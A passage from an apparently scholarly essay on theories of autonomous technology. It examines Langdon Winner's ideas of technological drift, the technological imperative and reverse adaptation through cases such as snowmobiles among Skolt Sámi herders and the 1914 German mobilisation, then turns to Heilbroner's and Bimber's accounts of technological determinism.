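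Winner goes further, arguing that over two centuries people have learned that inventions end up doing more than their makers intended, and have come to rely on it. Valdemar Poulsen could not have foreseen all the uses of his magnetic recorder, nor Philo Farnsworth the social meaning of his television tube. If each device did only what its inventor planned, the world would be much poorer. A society that wants progress therefore accepts unknown results in advance and treats the bad ones as necessary evils. Winner calls this a "voluntary determinism", which serves people well as long as they don't ask about the outcomes too early. He notes that social scientists began studying television's effects on children only after children had been watching it for almost thirty years.

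This argument explains a good deal, but Winner moves too quickly from accepting a risk, as the builder of the bad tanker did, to intending the harm. His phrase describes negligence better than it describes intention. It is also unclear who accepts the risk. The young men who bought snowmobiles early knew they were taking a financial risk, but the families who later had to sell their reindeer had not agreed to take any risk.

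Winner also writes that precautions against a new technology were virtually unheard of until recently. That is an exaggeration, because American law has required drug makers since 1938 to test new medicines for safety before selling them. The drug laws suggest that people can withdraw their advance acceptance of new technology, at least for one kind of product. This supports Winner's word "voluntary" but makes "determinism" look too strong.

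### Why the losers organise too late

Drift is a problem for pluralism, a common theory of democracy. Pluralists such as the political scientists David Truman and Robert Dahl hold that people know their interests, form groups to defend them and bargain with other groups over scarce resources. James Madison laid the foundations of this view in the eighteenth century. Winner sees its weak point as the assumption that people know their interests in time. People often don't find out that a new technology will harm them until it already has. By then a group can ask for compensation or a fairer share of the benefits, but it can no longer prevent the change. Winner calls this "barndoor closure", after the habit of shutting the barn once the horses have gone.

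The snowmobile shows how this could happen. In the winter of 1962–63, the people who would later give up herding could not have objected as a group, because no one could have said who they would be. Anyone trying to organise them a few years later would have been dealing with people who had already bought machines or were giving up their reindeer.

But people do sometimes organise in time. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner before one had flown, after several years of campaigning against sonic booms and other expected harms. The campaigners had an advantage the Skolts lacked, because military jets had already shown people what a sonic boom was like. So Winner's argument applies best when the harm is new or builds up slowly. It also doesn't explain why the herders who objected to Finland's subsidy policy lost, since they knew their interest soon enough.

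### Technology assessment

Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s thought technology assessment could solve this problem. It means studying a technology's likely effects early enough for officials and citizens to act before it spreads. Winner quotes a report whose writers included the physicist Harvey Brooks and the economist Herbert Simon. The writers observed that no institution was responsible for making the strongest possible case against a technical trend, and they urged the government to involve as many parts of society as it could in assessment.

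Winner calls proposals like this a patch job on liberal theory. He doubts that more data will help as long as people remain confused about what it means to choose or control a technology. He also suspects that the assessors are unwilling to use what they learn. A National Academy of Sciences report on assessment repeatedly stated that its aim was not to curb or restrain technology, and Winner compares these assurances to a ritual oath. His suspicion was reasonable, though an assessor who promises not to stop anything may still persuade someone to change a design.

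The United States was already trying the idea when Winner's book came out. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board of members from both parties and both chambers. The office produced about 750 studies before Congress ended its funding in 1995. It could advise but had no power to stop a project. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose. A 1984 paper for the office described a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles as so unlikely that it should not guide policy, but the Reagan administration continued its missile defence programme.

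In the lie-detector case, the assessment came decades after the technology and may have helped restrict it. The missile paper came early and had much less effect. This fits Winner's view that a lack of information is not the main problem. But the office helped members of Congress understand technical questions, and nobody knows which bad projects they would have approved without it. A new Republican majority chose to close the office to save money, so its closure wasn't an example of drift.

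### Collingridge's dilemma

The British writer David Collingridge gave the problem of timing its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Winner's argument about pluralism covers the early ignorance, and Collingridge adds the later difficulty of making changes, which economists went on to study as lock-in.

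The prices and numbers of snowmobiles show roughly how fast the cost of going back rises. At 1969 prices, the four machines of late 1962 were worth between $4,000 and $5,600. The herding association could have bought them back and banned them, but nobody yet had grounds to do so, since the owners were still working out how to use them. The 335 machines in use a few years later were worth between $335,000 and $469,000. Restoring the old system would also have taken more than buying back the machines. Herders had sold their draft reindeer for racing in other parts of Lapland, so new ones would have had to be trained, and the herds would have had to be tamed again.

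Because he expected forecasts to fail, Collingridge recommended technologies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out badly. This is sensible advice, but following it also costs money, as when a city pays for both buses and a tram line in case the buses prove inadequate. The dilemma is not absolute either, since late control is often expensive but still possible, as the removal of lead from petrol showed.

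### The technological imperative

Some changes are requirements of a technology rather than side effects, because it cannot work without them. Winner argues that anyone who wants a result and has chosen a device to achieve it must also supply whatever the device requires to run. Those supplies have requirements of their own, so each obligation creates further ones. Ellul had described the same links between techniques, but Winner traces the necessity to people's own purposes, since they have to continue only if they still want the result.

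Winner divides the requirements into two kinds. Instrumental requirements are the other devices and forms of organisation that a device needs to be useful. A car needs factories, repair shops, fuel stations and roads, and in practice also driving lessons and traffic laws. Economic requirements are resources, and a new technology can make a resource newly scarce. Winner points out that there was no shortage of hearts, with one per person, until surgeons learned to transplant them.

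The snowmobile started a chain of this kind. A draft reindeer eats lichen that grows nearby, but a snowmobile needs petrol and spare parts from far away, which its owner must buy with cash. Pelto called this growing dependence on outside supplies "de-localisation". To earn the cash, herders needed to sell more meat or keep bigger herds, and bigger herds put more pressure on the grazing land. The growing meat trade in turn required new meat inspection laws.

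Some of the requirements were in place before the first herder bought a machine. Utsjoki had had a road to the south since 1957, a local Sámi man owned a repair garage, a nearby village had a mechanic, and a bank arranged loans. Winner sees the same order of events on a larger scale in countries that set out to modernise. Their governments study what industrial nations have and build the preconditions first, so that, as he puts it, the effects in a certain sense come before the cause.

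Drift and the imperative are easy to confuse because both produce results that nobody wanted for their own sake. They differ in whether the device depends on the result. Snowmobiles could not run without petrol, so the need for petrol was part of the imperative. The families' loss of their herds was drift, because the snowmobiles would have run just as well if every family had kept its animals. People can also list many of the imperative's requirements in advance, although Winner warns that they rarely know them all when they start. In this case the imperative led to drift, because the need for petrol money helped push the poorest families out of herding.

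Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra*, argues that the snowmobile never had the same revolutionary effect among the reindeer nomads of the Russian north. Soviet factories built one based on a Ski-Doo model, and it reached the tundra in the mid to late 1970s. But distances were long, and fuel and spare parts were hard to get. Soviet planners put more effort into aircraft and helicopters, which in some regions flew herders out for shifts of a month or two. The herders' older ways of travelling with their animals were also convenient enough to keep. Stammler calls his evidence anecdotal, since he was not studying technology at the time, and he also thinks accounts of the Nordic countries overstate the effect of mechanised transport. Still, the comparison suggests that a snowmobile changes a society much less if the people around it cannot or will not supply what it needs.

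Winner's treatment of electricity is less convincing. He observes that people come to treat the requirements of such a technology as a moral standard, so that anyone who questions them seems malicious or mad. A society that runs on electricity needs power stations, but the number it needs is not fixed. A typical new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the mid-1970s. Thirty years later, after states and the federal government had set efficiency standards, a new one used about 500. The owner of a refrigerator needs power, but how much, and from what source, is partly a political decision. People who build power stations have an interest in presenting that decision as a necessity.

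### What is special about technology

Winner admits that neither process is unique to technology. The Athenian poet Solon warned that nobody can tell how an action will end once it has begun, and Winner traces the same thought through Machiavelli to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that an action has boundless consequences because each one sets off others. He also says that any serious commitment brings unforeseen obligations, and compares having a technology to having a child. If both processes occur in everything people do, why does technology need its own theory?

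Part of Winner's answer is that the requirements of a technology are more routine and extensive than those of a child. He borrows another part from Arendt, who thought that scientists now start processes in nature whose outcome nobody can predict. He ends the chapter by returning to the expectation that people command what they have made. That expectation explains why a failure of control is disturbing, but it doesn't show that control fails more often with machines than with laws or wars.

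A more concrete difference may be that a law can be repealed. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after bootleggers had grown rich from it. Repeal took a constitutional amendment, but there was one rule to repeal and a procedure for repealing it. The snowmobile came through hundreds of separate purchases, and no vote could have undone them all at once. Languages and religions also spread from person to person, but few people have to spend money to keep using a language, whereas snowmobile owners had to buy fuel and sold reindeer to cover the expense.

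Winner claims only that words like "chosen" do not apply to some important kinds of technical change. He invites readers to send him a list of changes that were truly voluntary and promises to reply with a list in agreement. The snowmobile case supports his claim for the first few years in Sevettijärvi, but much less clearly for the period after 1995, when the Finnish state was deciding which herds to pay for.

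## Winner on reverse adaptation and the loss of agency, 1977

In the later chapters of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner describes what he calls reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to fit the means available. Drift and the technological imperative also change people's circumstances, but can leave their purposes alone. A Skolt herder who bought petrol for his snowmobile, for example, still wanted to gather his reindeer and get home, as he had before.

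Winner thinks that in large technical systems, hardly anyone now takes part in the whole process of using a tool. People usually think of that process as having a purpose, comparing a few ways of achieving it, using the best one and judging the result against the purpose. In these systems, most people encounter only the finished product. Winner calls their role "utilization" instead of "use", since a person who turns on a tap had no say in where the water comes from or how the company treats it.

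Winner accepts that people are still part of the process, and points out that even Ellul has them desiring, deciding and acting at every step. If technology is a car, Winner thinks it still has a driver, but the relationship between the two is not always the one we expect.

### How people's ends change

Winner argues that people start with general ends, such as moving about, talking to others and eating, but come to demand particular instruments: a car, a telephone, a refrigerator and a convenient supermarket. Each instrument depends on a chain of others, so anyone who wants one ends up supporting the whole chain. He remarks that whenever he switches on his typewriter, he votes for everything his electricity company does.

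These examples mix the technological imperative with reverse adaptation. A woman who lives in a suburb without buses needs a car, which is the technological imperative as a household experiences it, but her purpose is still to get to work, and she might be glad to take a train. Her ends have changed only if she would still want the car when a train served her equally well, or if she has come to judge a town by how easy it is to drive through. Winner doesn't separate the two cases, and only the second fits his definition of reverse adaptation.

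His account of standards is clearer. Efficiency and speed are sensible standards in a factory, but people start to apply them to leisure, learning and conversation. Speed-reading courses, for example, teach students to take in more words per minute, whereas Nietzsche advised readers to go for a walk and think about what they had read. Winner gives two explanations. One comes from the psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who thought that families and schools trained problem-solving and self-control so heavily that these habits came to dominate the rest of the personality. The other is that when everyone in an institution assumes the goal is settled, only arguments about method have any effect, and people gradually stop discussing the goal. Mars Hill Audio quotes an earlier version of this idea from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote that technique turns means into ends and that know-how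 "takes on an ultimate value".

Measurement can have the same effect, as in Winner's example of the machine-scored school test. A computer can score only what a student can mark in pencilled squares during a four-hour examination. Colleges use the scores, so students practise for the test, teachers spend less time on whatever it leaves out, and the school ends up aiming at what the test can record. Winner quotes an official of the testing organisation who had heard from teachers that schools would not value writing if the College Board, which ran the main American entrance tests, did not require it.

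The College Board added a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005, made it optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021. So the people who ran the test could change it, and they responded to complaints like those Winner reported. But the essay also gave students something new to practise. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at sample essays in 2005 and found that longer ones got higher marks and that factual errors weren't penalised.

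### How organisations come to plan their own ends

Winner applies the same idea to very large systems, such as those that supply electricity or build aircraft. Their parts depend on one another and on outside suppliers. A power company, for example, may need ten years to build a station. Its managers may buy a mine if they cannot rely on the coal supply, or sign a twenty-year contract with the railway if they cannot rely on its service. Winner calls this combination of foresight and control "planning", and he thinks large systems would break down without it.

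Demand is uncertain as well. If people come to want less electricity over those ten years, the company will have built a station it cannot pay for. Its managers therefore have the same reason to influence demand that they had to secure the coal. The station was supposed to serve an independent need, but the managers now treat that need as one more input to control. Winner notes that this looks irrational if reason is a matter of fitting means to ends, but highly rational if it is a matter of arranging the parts of a system in good order.

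Winner often writes as if the system decided these things, though he explains that he uses "system" to mean an aggregate of people and equipment. The argument still works if we say that managers decided them, but it becomes less strange. Managers who shape demand to protect their investment are steering the outcome for their own benefit. To show that no one is in control, he also has to show that other managers would have to do much the same.

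### Five patterns

Winner lists five ways organisations take control of the ends they are supposed to serve. He does not claim that any of them is universal.

Winner argues that companies can control their markets. He relies on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who described how large firms buy their suppliers, dictate terms to smaller businesses or replace the market with long contracts. In 1926, for instance, General Motors finished buying the company that made its car bodies. Winner considers it nostalgic to think that markets can control firms this large. He turned out to be wrong about American carmakers, since Japanese manufacturers took a large share of their domestic sales and General Motors went bankrupt in 2009.

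Organisations can also control their regulators. Winner's examples include railways, oil companies and utilities, as well as public bodies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, which he thinks could more or less write its own instructions. There are exceptions here too. The year after his book appeared, Congress deregulated the airlines against the wishes of most big carriers, and later abolished the board that had protected them from competition.

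An organisation that has finished its task can look for a new mission. After the Moon landings, officials at the American space agency NASA proposed a space shuttle, new kinds of aircraft and expeditions to the planets. Winner thinks the basic argument was always that the country should not break up the team. He suggests that if society considers an organisation important, and the organisation needs a new purpose to survive, politicians will support that purpose whatever its value. NASA's history supports this only in part. President Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972, but NASA's share of federal spending fell from about 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% ten years later. Winner also cites the American supersonic airliner, but its cancellation counts against him. The pattern also occurs outside advanced technology. The American charity now called March of Dimes began by fighting polio and turned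 to birth defects once there was a vaccine.

Firms can create the needs they serve. Winner refuses to call these needs false, because a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does feel that he needs one. But Winner argues that the need is not independent of the company that sells the device. He grants that people have always wanted some version of what was available, but says firms now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did before. In 1956, for example, American utilities and appliance makers began a national campaign for all-electric homes. Advertising has limits, though. Ford promoted its new Edsel heavily in 1957 and dropped the car two years later because too few people bought it.

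Finally, officials and managers can announce a crisis, usually a threat or a shortage. They choose what to report from information that outsiders lack, though Winner doesn't accuse them of lying. Outsiders can therefore agree that there is a shortage but cannot ask what alternatives exist. He says that the US Department of Defense could always discover a "gap" where it wanted money. In the late 1950s, for example, politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. Winner also mentions power companies that warned of an energy crisis while spending millions advertising appliances that used more power.

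### The test Winner proposed

Exceptions to the five patterns are about as easy to find as examples, so the question is how common each is. Winner recognizes this and sets out two opposing models, one in which society directs its technical systems and one in which it serves their requirements. He says that they lead to different predictions. He suggests that one conceivable test is to work out how much of the US federal budget, or of annual consumer spending, reflects each process. He then says that performing such tests is not his present purpose, and continues developing the theory.

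The test would be difficult, because the same spending can reflect both processes. A road budget pays for repairs that drivers want and for new roads that mainly benefit the builders. Counting how many organisations survive is easier. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that of 175 US government organisations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed fifty years later. Winner would expect this, but an agency may also survive because its original task never ended, as with tax collection. The count therefore does not show how many survivors had to invent a reason to exist.

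### Does it matter who is in charge?

A Marxist would say that the five patterns only show a ruling class presenting its interests as necessities. Winner answers that whichever class holds power will have to take roughly the same steps to maintain and expand the technical systems on which society depends. His evidence is the Russian Revolution. Lenin believed capitalism had simplified administration so much that anyone who could read and do basic arithmetic could take part, so the division between workers and administrators would disappear. Winner replies that advanced technology needs more specialised roles, and that a revolution which keeps the factories will also keep the hierarchy. Soviet history is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that party officials wanted to keep their power.

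Countries that faced the same technical problem make a better comparison. After oil prices rose sharply in 1973–74, France built nuclear reactors that eventually produced about three-quarters of its electricity. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished nuclear power station, and it never started up. Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985. All three countries kept their electricity supply going, and no government could have done otherwise for long. To that extent Winner is right. But the countries made different choices between nuclear power and other sources, and the choice mattered a great deal to the people who argued about it.

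### Where Winner breaks with Ellul

Ellul expected technical systems to end up under a single state. Because they depend on one another, somebody has to coordinate them, and he thought only the state could plan on that scale. Winner accepts most of this argument, but objects that just before everything merged into one system, there would be a number of very large organisations practised at resisting outside control, with the motive and strength to resist merging. He therefore expects power to be dispersed among the systems that supply electricity, defence, transport and so on, with demands running from them to the state.

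Winner therefore uses the word technocracy for any public decision in which the needs of existing systems have displaced a free choice of ends. He thinks ordinary politicians and voters can make such decisions without a class of experts holding power at the centre. A senator who knows nothing about aircraft will vote for a bomber because a factory in his state needs the contract. Winner's version also fits the idea of a loss of control without a controller better than Ellul's does, because a state that coordinated every technical system would look very much like a controller.

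Winner also disagrees with Ellul about what autonomy is. He thinks Ellul means it almost literally when he calls technique "a reality in itself", as a spirit that arises from the whole although nobody put it there. Winner suggests an alternative for sceptics, based on a comparison with the soul. People who do not believe in the soul can use the word for parts of human life that science has yet to explain, and they will need it less as science advances. Winner thinks the idea of autonomous technology similarly fills a gap between the complicated things people live with and their ability to understand them.

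Winner still has to explain how a lack of understanding leads to a lack of control, because people can have either one without the other. Most drivers can steer a car without knowing how the engine works, and astronomers understand eclipses but cannot stop them.

### Manifest and concealed complexity

Winner uses the term "manifest social complexity" for a society with so many specialised parts and connections that nobody can understand the whole. Each specialist knows a small area and takes the rest on trust. The writer Arthur Koestler had blamed modern people for refusing to learn how their taps and light switches worked. Winner thinks this is unfair, because nobody could learn more than a small part of what they would need to know. Even if everyone knows more than their grandparents did, each person's share of the available knowledge gets smaller.

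Concealed electronic complexity appears when designers move these connections into computers. An airline clerk who booked a seat by telephone and card index could explain each step to a customer. When a computer does the booking, the steps still exist, but neither the clerk nor the customer can see them.

Winner accepts that people gain a great deal from systems they don't understand. They can fly without understanding airlines, for example, and have more free time as a result. But he argues that their lack of understanding still matters, because people who know a system only as customers have no influence over its design. Some hoped that a new science would unify specialized knowledge. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy spent years on a general systems theory, meant to find principles common to physical, biological and social systems, but later complained that it had become another academic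 specialty.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody needs to see the whole. In his view, officials make small changes, bargain with one another and look after their own areas, and most important values have some agency defending them. Winner asks why these separate adjustments should add up to anything good. He points to modern cities, where one improvement after another has produced a good deal of chaos. Lindblom had said that some kinds of change must come slowly for society to cope with them, but snowmobiles spread quickly among the reindeer herders. Neither writer gives a rule for telling in advance which changes are slow enough.

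Winner's first example of how complexity can mislead the people in charge is the American bombing of North Vietnam. A 1966 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that worked for the Pentagon, found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Military analysts had counted the bridges and roads destroyed and followed the fighting in the South, but they had not systematically connected the two. As with the school tests, the analysts reported what they could count.

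The study supports Winner's larger conclusion less well, because its findings reached the people in charge. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued for limiting the bombing that autumn. President Johnson continued it for another two years, then ordered a halt in 1968. Ignorance helps explain the early bombing, but after 1966 the president was choosing to continue it.

### The German mobilisation of 1 August 1914

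Winner's most dramatic example is the start of the First World War. On 1 August 1914, after Russia failed to answer a German ultimatum, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered a general mobilisation. The German war plan, which staff officers had worked on in various forms since 1892, began with a rapid attack in the west. It required the army to call up and transport two million men. A single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and the timetable specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time.

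Later that day, the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might be willing to keep France neutral. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke said it could not be done. The arrangements had taken a year to complete, and an army sent east without them would be a disorganised mob with no supplies.

Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman and reports her evidence that the Germans could have halted the plan after all. He thinks this makes little difference, because the Kaiser knew only how to start the process and could not have stopped it on the day.

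The evidence comes largely from General Hermann von Staab, who was in charge of the military railways. The blog Chicago Boyz (2018) recounts how Staab took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department and wrote a book full of charts to prove him wrong. According to Weapons and Warfare, the book came out in 1925 and showed how Germany could have moved four armies from west to east. Staab was defending his department's reputation, so his charts are not impartial. But HistoryNet reports that the railway staff practised rerouting trains every year, and that Moltke never asked Staab whether a change was possible. It also reports that there was a plan for an attack in the east. The general staff had kept such a plan up to date until 1913, when Moltke abandoned it. The army therefore lacked a current alternative because of a decision Moltke himself had made sixteen months earlier.

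The Kaiser was also less helpless than he appears in Winner's account. That evening he ordered a division not to enter Luxembourg, although an advance party had already crossed the border. He told Moltke to go ahead only after a telegram from King George V made clear that there was no British offer. In a message to the King, quoted in *Weapons and Warfare*, the Kaiser said that "technical reasons" prevented him from cancelling the mobilisation but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. He evidently believed that he could still choose where to send the army.

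Historians no longer accept the later suggestion by David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, that Europe slid into war without any government being responsible. In the 1960s, the German historian Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on Germany's leaders. More recent historians disagree about how to divide it, and Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads it much more widely, but they all write about decisions that particular people made. One of those people was Moltke, who warned the chancellor on 29 July, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

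Historians even dispute whether the plan existed. Zuber, in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, describes how retired officers after the war presented a memorandum by Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, as a nearly infallible plan that Moltke had failed to understand. Other military historians have strongly opposed Zuber's claim that there never was a Schlieffen plan, but his argument is still a reason for caution with any post-war officer's account of what Moltke could have done, including Staab's.

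The timetable did make a late change dangerous, and this is the part of Winner's argument that holds up. An army caught halfway between two fronts might have been unable to fight on either. But the Kaiser told Moltke that Moltke's uncle, an earlier and more famous chief of staff, would have given a different answer. If he was right, the outcome depended on who held the office. Moltke's claim that the change was impossible looks more like a technical argument an official used to end a discussion than a necessity that would have bound anyone.

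### When nobody can be held responsible

In a complex organisation, it can be hard to find anyone who will admit to a particular act. Winner mentions a presidential panel that investigated the Pentagon in the late 1960s and often could not find out where important decisions had been made. His more serious examples are two trials. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, claimed that he had been a small cog in a vast system. Lawyers for Lieutenant William Calley, whose soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, made a similar case. Winner observes that this arrangement protects everyone except the victims, since Calley was supposedly too close to the killing to be at fault, while his superiors said that they were too far away to know about it.

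Distance may also make it easier to kill. Winner cites a retired general who had noticed in war games that officers with remote weapons were much more willing to use enormous firepower. Senior officials can also arrange not to hear about what their subordinates do, so that they can later truthfully deny knowing about it. This practice, known as plausible deniability, shows that people can use complexity as well as suffer from it, because an official who arranges his own ignorance is still exercising control.

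The courts rejected both defences. Israel hanged Eichmann in 1962, and later research has shown that he was a committed Nazi who boasted of his work, not the cog he claimed to be. An American court martial convicted Calley of murder in 1971, but he served only about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest, and was the only soldier convicted over the massacre. Winner's worry therefore seems justified for the people higher up. Even so, failing to find out who made a decision does not show that nobody made it.

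### Technology as legislation

Winner opens his last chapter with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which he reads as a story about neglect. Victor Frankenstein creates a living being, runs away from it, and accepts responsibility only when it is too late. Winner thinks modern societies treat technology much the same way. They put great effort into making something new and then very little into deciding what place it should have in people's lives.

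Winner contrasts his view with that of most reformers, who think that technology needs legislation and try to predict the risks, put a price on the harm and share the costs fairly. He sees technology as itself a kind of legislation. A motorway or an assembly line determines much of what people do each day, as a law might, but few citizens debate it as they would a constitution. He compares the public to delegates who slept through the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787. He concludes that different ideas of political life require different technologies, so people who want a more democratic society will have to build it with other machines and organisations.

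This is a useful comparison, but it leads Winner to underrate ordinary regulation. He claims that whether people use a technology matters far more than how they use it. American efficiency standards for refrigerators count against this, since households kept their refrigerators and used far less power to run them.

Winner argues that people should take part in designing the technologies they will have to live with. These technologies should also be easy to change and simple enough for non-experts to understand, and they should not make people too dependent on them. He admits that these proposals sound utopian, mainly because existing systems already take up the available space and resources. He also thinks nobody yet knows enough to build real alternatives.

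### Luddism as a way of learning

To get that knowledge, Winner proposes "epistemological Luddism", disconnecting a technology for a while to find out what it does. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Winner rules out taking sledgehammers to machines and doing anything that would endanger people. Instead, a group might agree to live without cars, television or telephones for a limited time and carefully record what they miss. Then they could decide whether to take the technology back, and on what terms. He also suggests that people could stop repairing some systems as they break down and look for something different.

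In *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), the German philosopher Nordmann values the idea because it is modest. He reads Winner as having no grand design for society and offering small experiences that make a familiar world look questionable. Nordmann also quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner said he had asked his students to give up a technology they depended on for one week and write down what happened.

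The American psychologist Chellis Glendinning took the book in a more radical direction in 1990, citing it in a neo-Luddite manifesto. The manifesto called for dismantling nuclear, genetic and computer technologies, among others, which goes well beyond a temporary experiment. Winner had expected people to accuse him of nihilism. In the preface to his later book *The Whale and the Reactor*, he complained that readers who easily see the positive purpose of literary criticism do not see it in criticism of technology. Others have drawn on his diagnosis without needing his remedy. Górski and Jarosławski mention in *We fertilize machines like bees to flowers* that Shoshana Zuboff quoted the 1977 book in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, her study of companies that profit from personal data.

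In the one-week experiment, a student who gives up her phone while all her friends keep theirs learns what it is like to be left out, but not what life would be like if nobody had a phone. The snowmobile case makes this weakness obvious, since the last man with a reindeer sled could not bring back the old roundups by himself. Learning about a whole system would require many people to disconnect at once, which could kill somebody if the system supplied water or electricity.

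Nordmann points out that the coronavirus pandemic was something like this larger experiment in 2020, though nobody had agreed to it. Airlines lost about two-thirds of their passenger traffic that year, but by 2024 traffic was higher than before the pandemic. By contrast, many office workers found that they did not need to commute every day, and a large number still work partly from home.

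## Critics of technological determinism, 1967–1997

Critics often class Ellul and Winner as technological determinists. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the philosopher Philip Brey reports that several sociologists have called the determinist view of technical change empirically inadequate. But the economist Robert Heilbroner made the best case for determinism. He claimed less than Ellul did, and most of his claims were conditional.

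### Heilbroner's argument

In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He asked whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes particular social relations on the people who use it.

Heilbroner thought that technologies develop in a fixed order, so no society could reach the steam-mill without going through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without going through electricity. One piece of evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Another was that technology advances in small steps, so nobody tried to get power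 from the atom in 1700. He also thought that many scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years later.

He explained the order by two constraints. People must know how to build a machine, and they need industries that can make its parts. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769 but had to wait years for someone who could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. An advance in one industry therefore depends on what many others can already do. It also depends on how much capital a society has accumulated.

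These constraints explain why some inventions have to wait, but not why people adopt them once they can. Heilbroner himself mentions that Hero of Alexandria built a small steam device in antiquity, long before anyone used steam to run a mill. He quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive, and takes such clusters as evidence that invention follows a sequence. But if there are 21 ways to fly, the state of knowledge leaves people many choices, as sociologists later argued from the history of the bicycle.

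Heilbroner's claim about prediction has had a fairly direct test. In 1967, the year his article appeared, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel of experts judge the list in 2002 and reported that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, though about 80% of those on computing and communications were. Technology therefore seems to have been predictable only in some fields, which is less than Heilbroner expected.

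Heilbroner argued that a technology needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision. A craftsman with a hand-mill could work at home and choose his hours, but people in a steam-powered factory had to be there when the engine was running. He noticed that this was also true in the Soviet Union. He wrote that Karl Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager.

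Heilbroner then qualified this argument. Societies differ in how much they invent, and they influence the direction of invention. Manufacturers in France and England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method took hold in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Engineers also design machines to suit the available workers and their wages, so machines reflect relations at work as well as shaping them. He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase from the philosopher William James.

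He also limited the problem to one historical period, which he called "high capitalism and low socialism". Before capitalism, no institution systematically directed invention toward production. Once markets did so, new machines spread wherever they were profitable, and the belief that governments should leave markets alone discouraged efforts to soften the effects. Technology then looked like an impersonal force to the people affected. Heilbroner expected this to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

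### Three meanings of determinism

The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx reprinted Heilbroner's article in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of thirteen essays. In another essay in the collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of technological determinism.

The law-like or "nomological" meaning of technological determinism is that the state of technology and the laws of nature together allow only one course of social change. The normative meaning is that people have come to judge by efficiency and productivity instead of moral or political standards, so technical considerations decide what happens. The third meaning is that technology has consequences nobody intended or can control.

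Bimber thought that only the law-like account counted as technological determinism. Strictly speaking, determinism means that nothing else could have happened, and technological determinism means that technology was the cause. The normative account fails this test because the cause is what people value, which could change. The unintended-consequences account fails it because an outcome can surprise everyone without having been inevitable. The Frailest Thing's review of *Does Technology Drive History?* treats Heilbroner as representative of the law-like account. It also reports Bimber's conclusion, reached by way of Karl Marx, that a theory of history meeting the law-like account's criteria would be implausible. Heilbroner fits the category only loosely, since he claimed no more than a "roughly ordered progression" that deserved further research.

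Ellul fits under two of the headings. He means his claims that technical progress is irreversible and grows geometrically as laws. His idea of automatism is closer to the normative account, because it depends on people putting efficiency first. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, mostly give him this normative reading. They say that a technological society still produces plenty of inefficient things, but that people pursue and justify new techniques in the name of efficiency.

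Winner's mechanisms also differ in kind. Drift is a theory of unintended consequences. Reverse adaptation is normative, since it concerns what people value. His account of complexity doesn't match any of Bimber's meanings of technological determinism. The technological imperative looks most like a law and resembles Heilbroner's point about workforces, but it applies only to people who still want the technology to work. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner dismissed as naive the idea that technology develops solely by an internal dynamic.

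Some common criticisms of determinism therefore do not apply to Winner's idea of drift. The essay *technological inevitability* (2008) argues against determinism by citing technologies that never fully developed, such as the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. These examples are good evidence against a fixed path of development but not against drift, because Winner's account does not require every invention to succeed. Betamax is a weak example even against Ellul, since it lost to another video recorder and households still got home video.

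Bimber's argument doesn't refute the normative account or the one about unintended consequences either. He shows that they are not determinism in the strict sense, but people may still be unable to steer an outcome that was never inevitable. Both accounts need evidence of their own. Someone who defends the normative account has to show that officials really do put efficiency above other values, and someone who defends drift has to show that nobody foresaw the result or was in a position to prevent it. (Allan Dafoe later proposed a different typology, which pays more attention to when such claims hold.)

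### An abstract noun in place of people

Leo Marx, a cultural historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the word "technology" itself. He called it a hazardous concept because it encourages reification, which means treating a set of human relations and decisions as if it were a thing that acts by itself.

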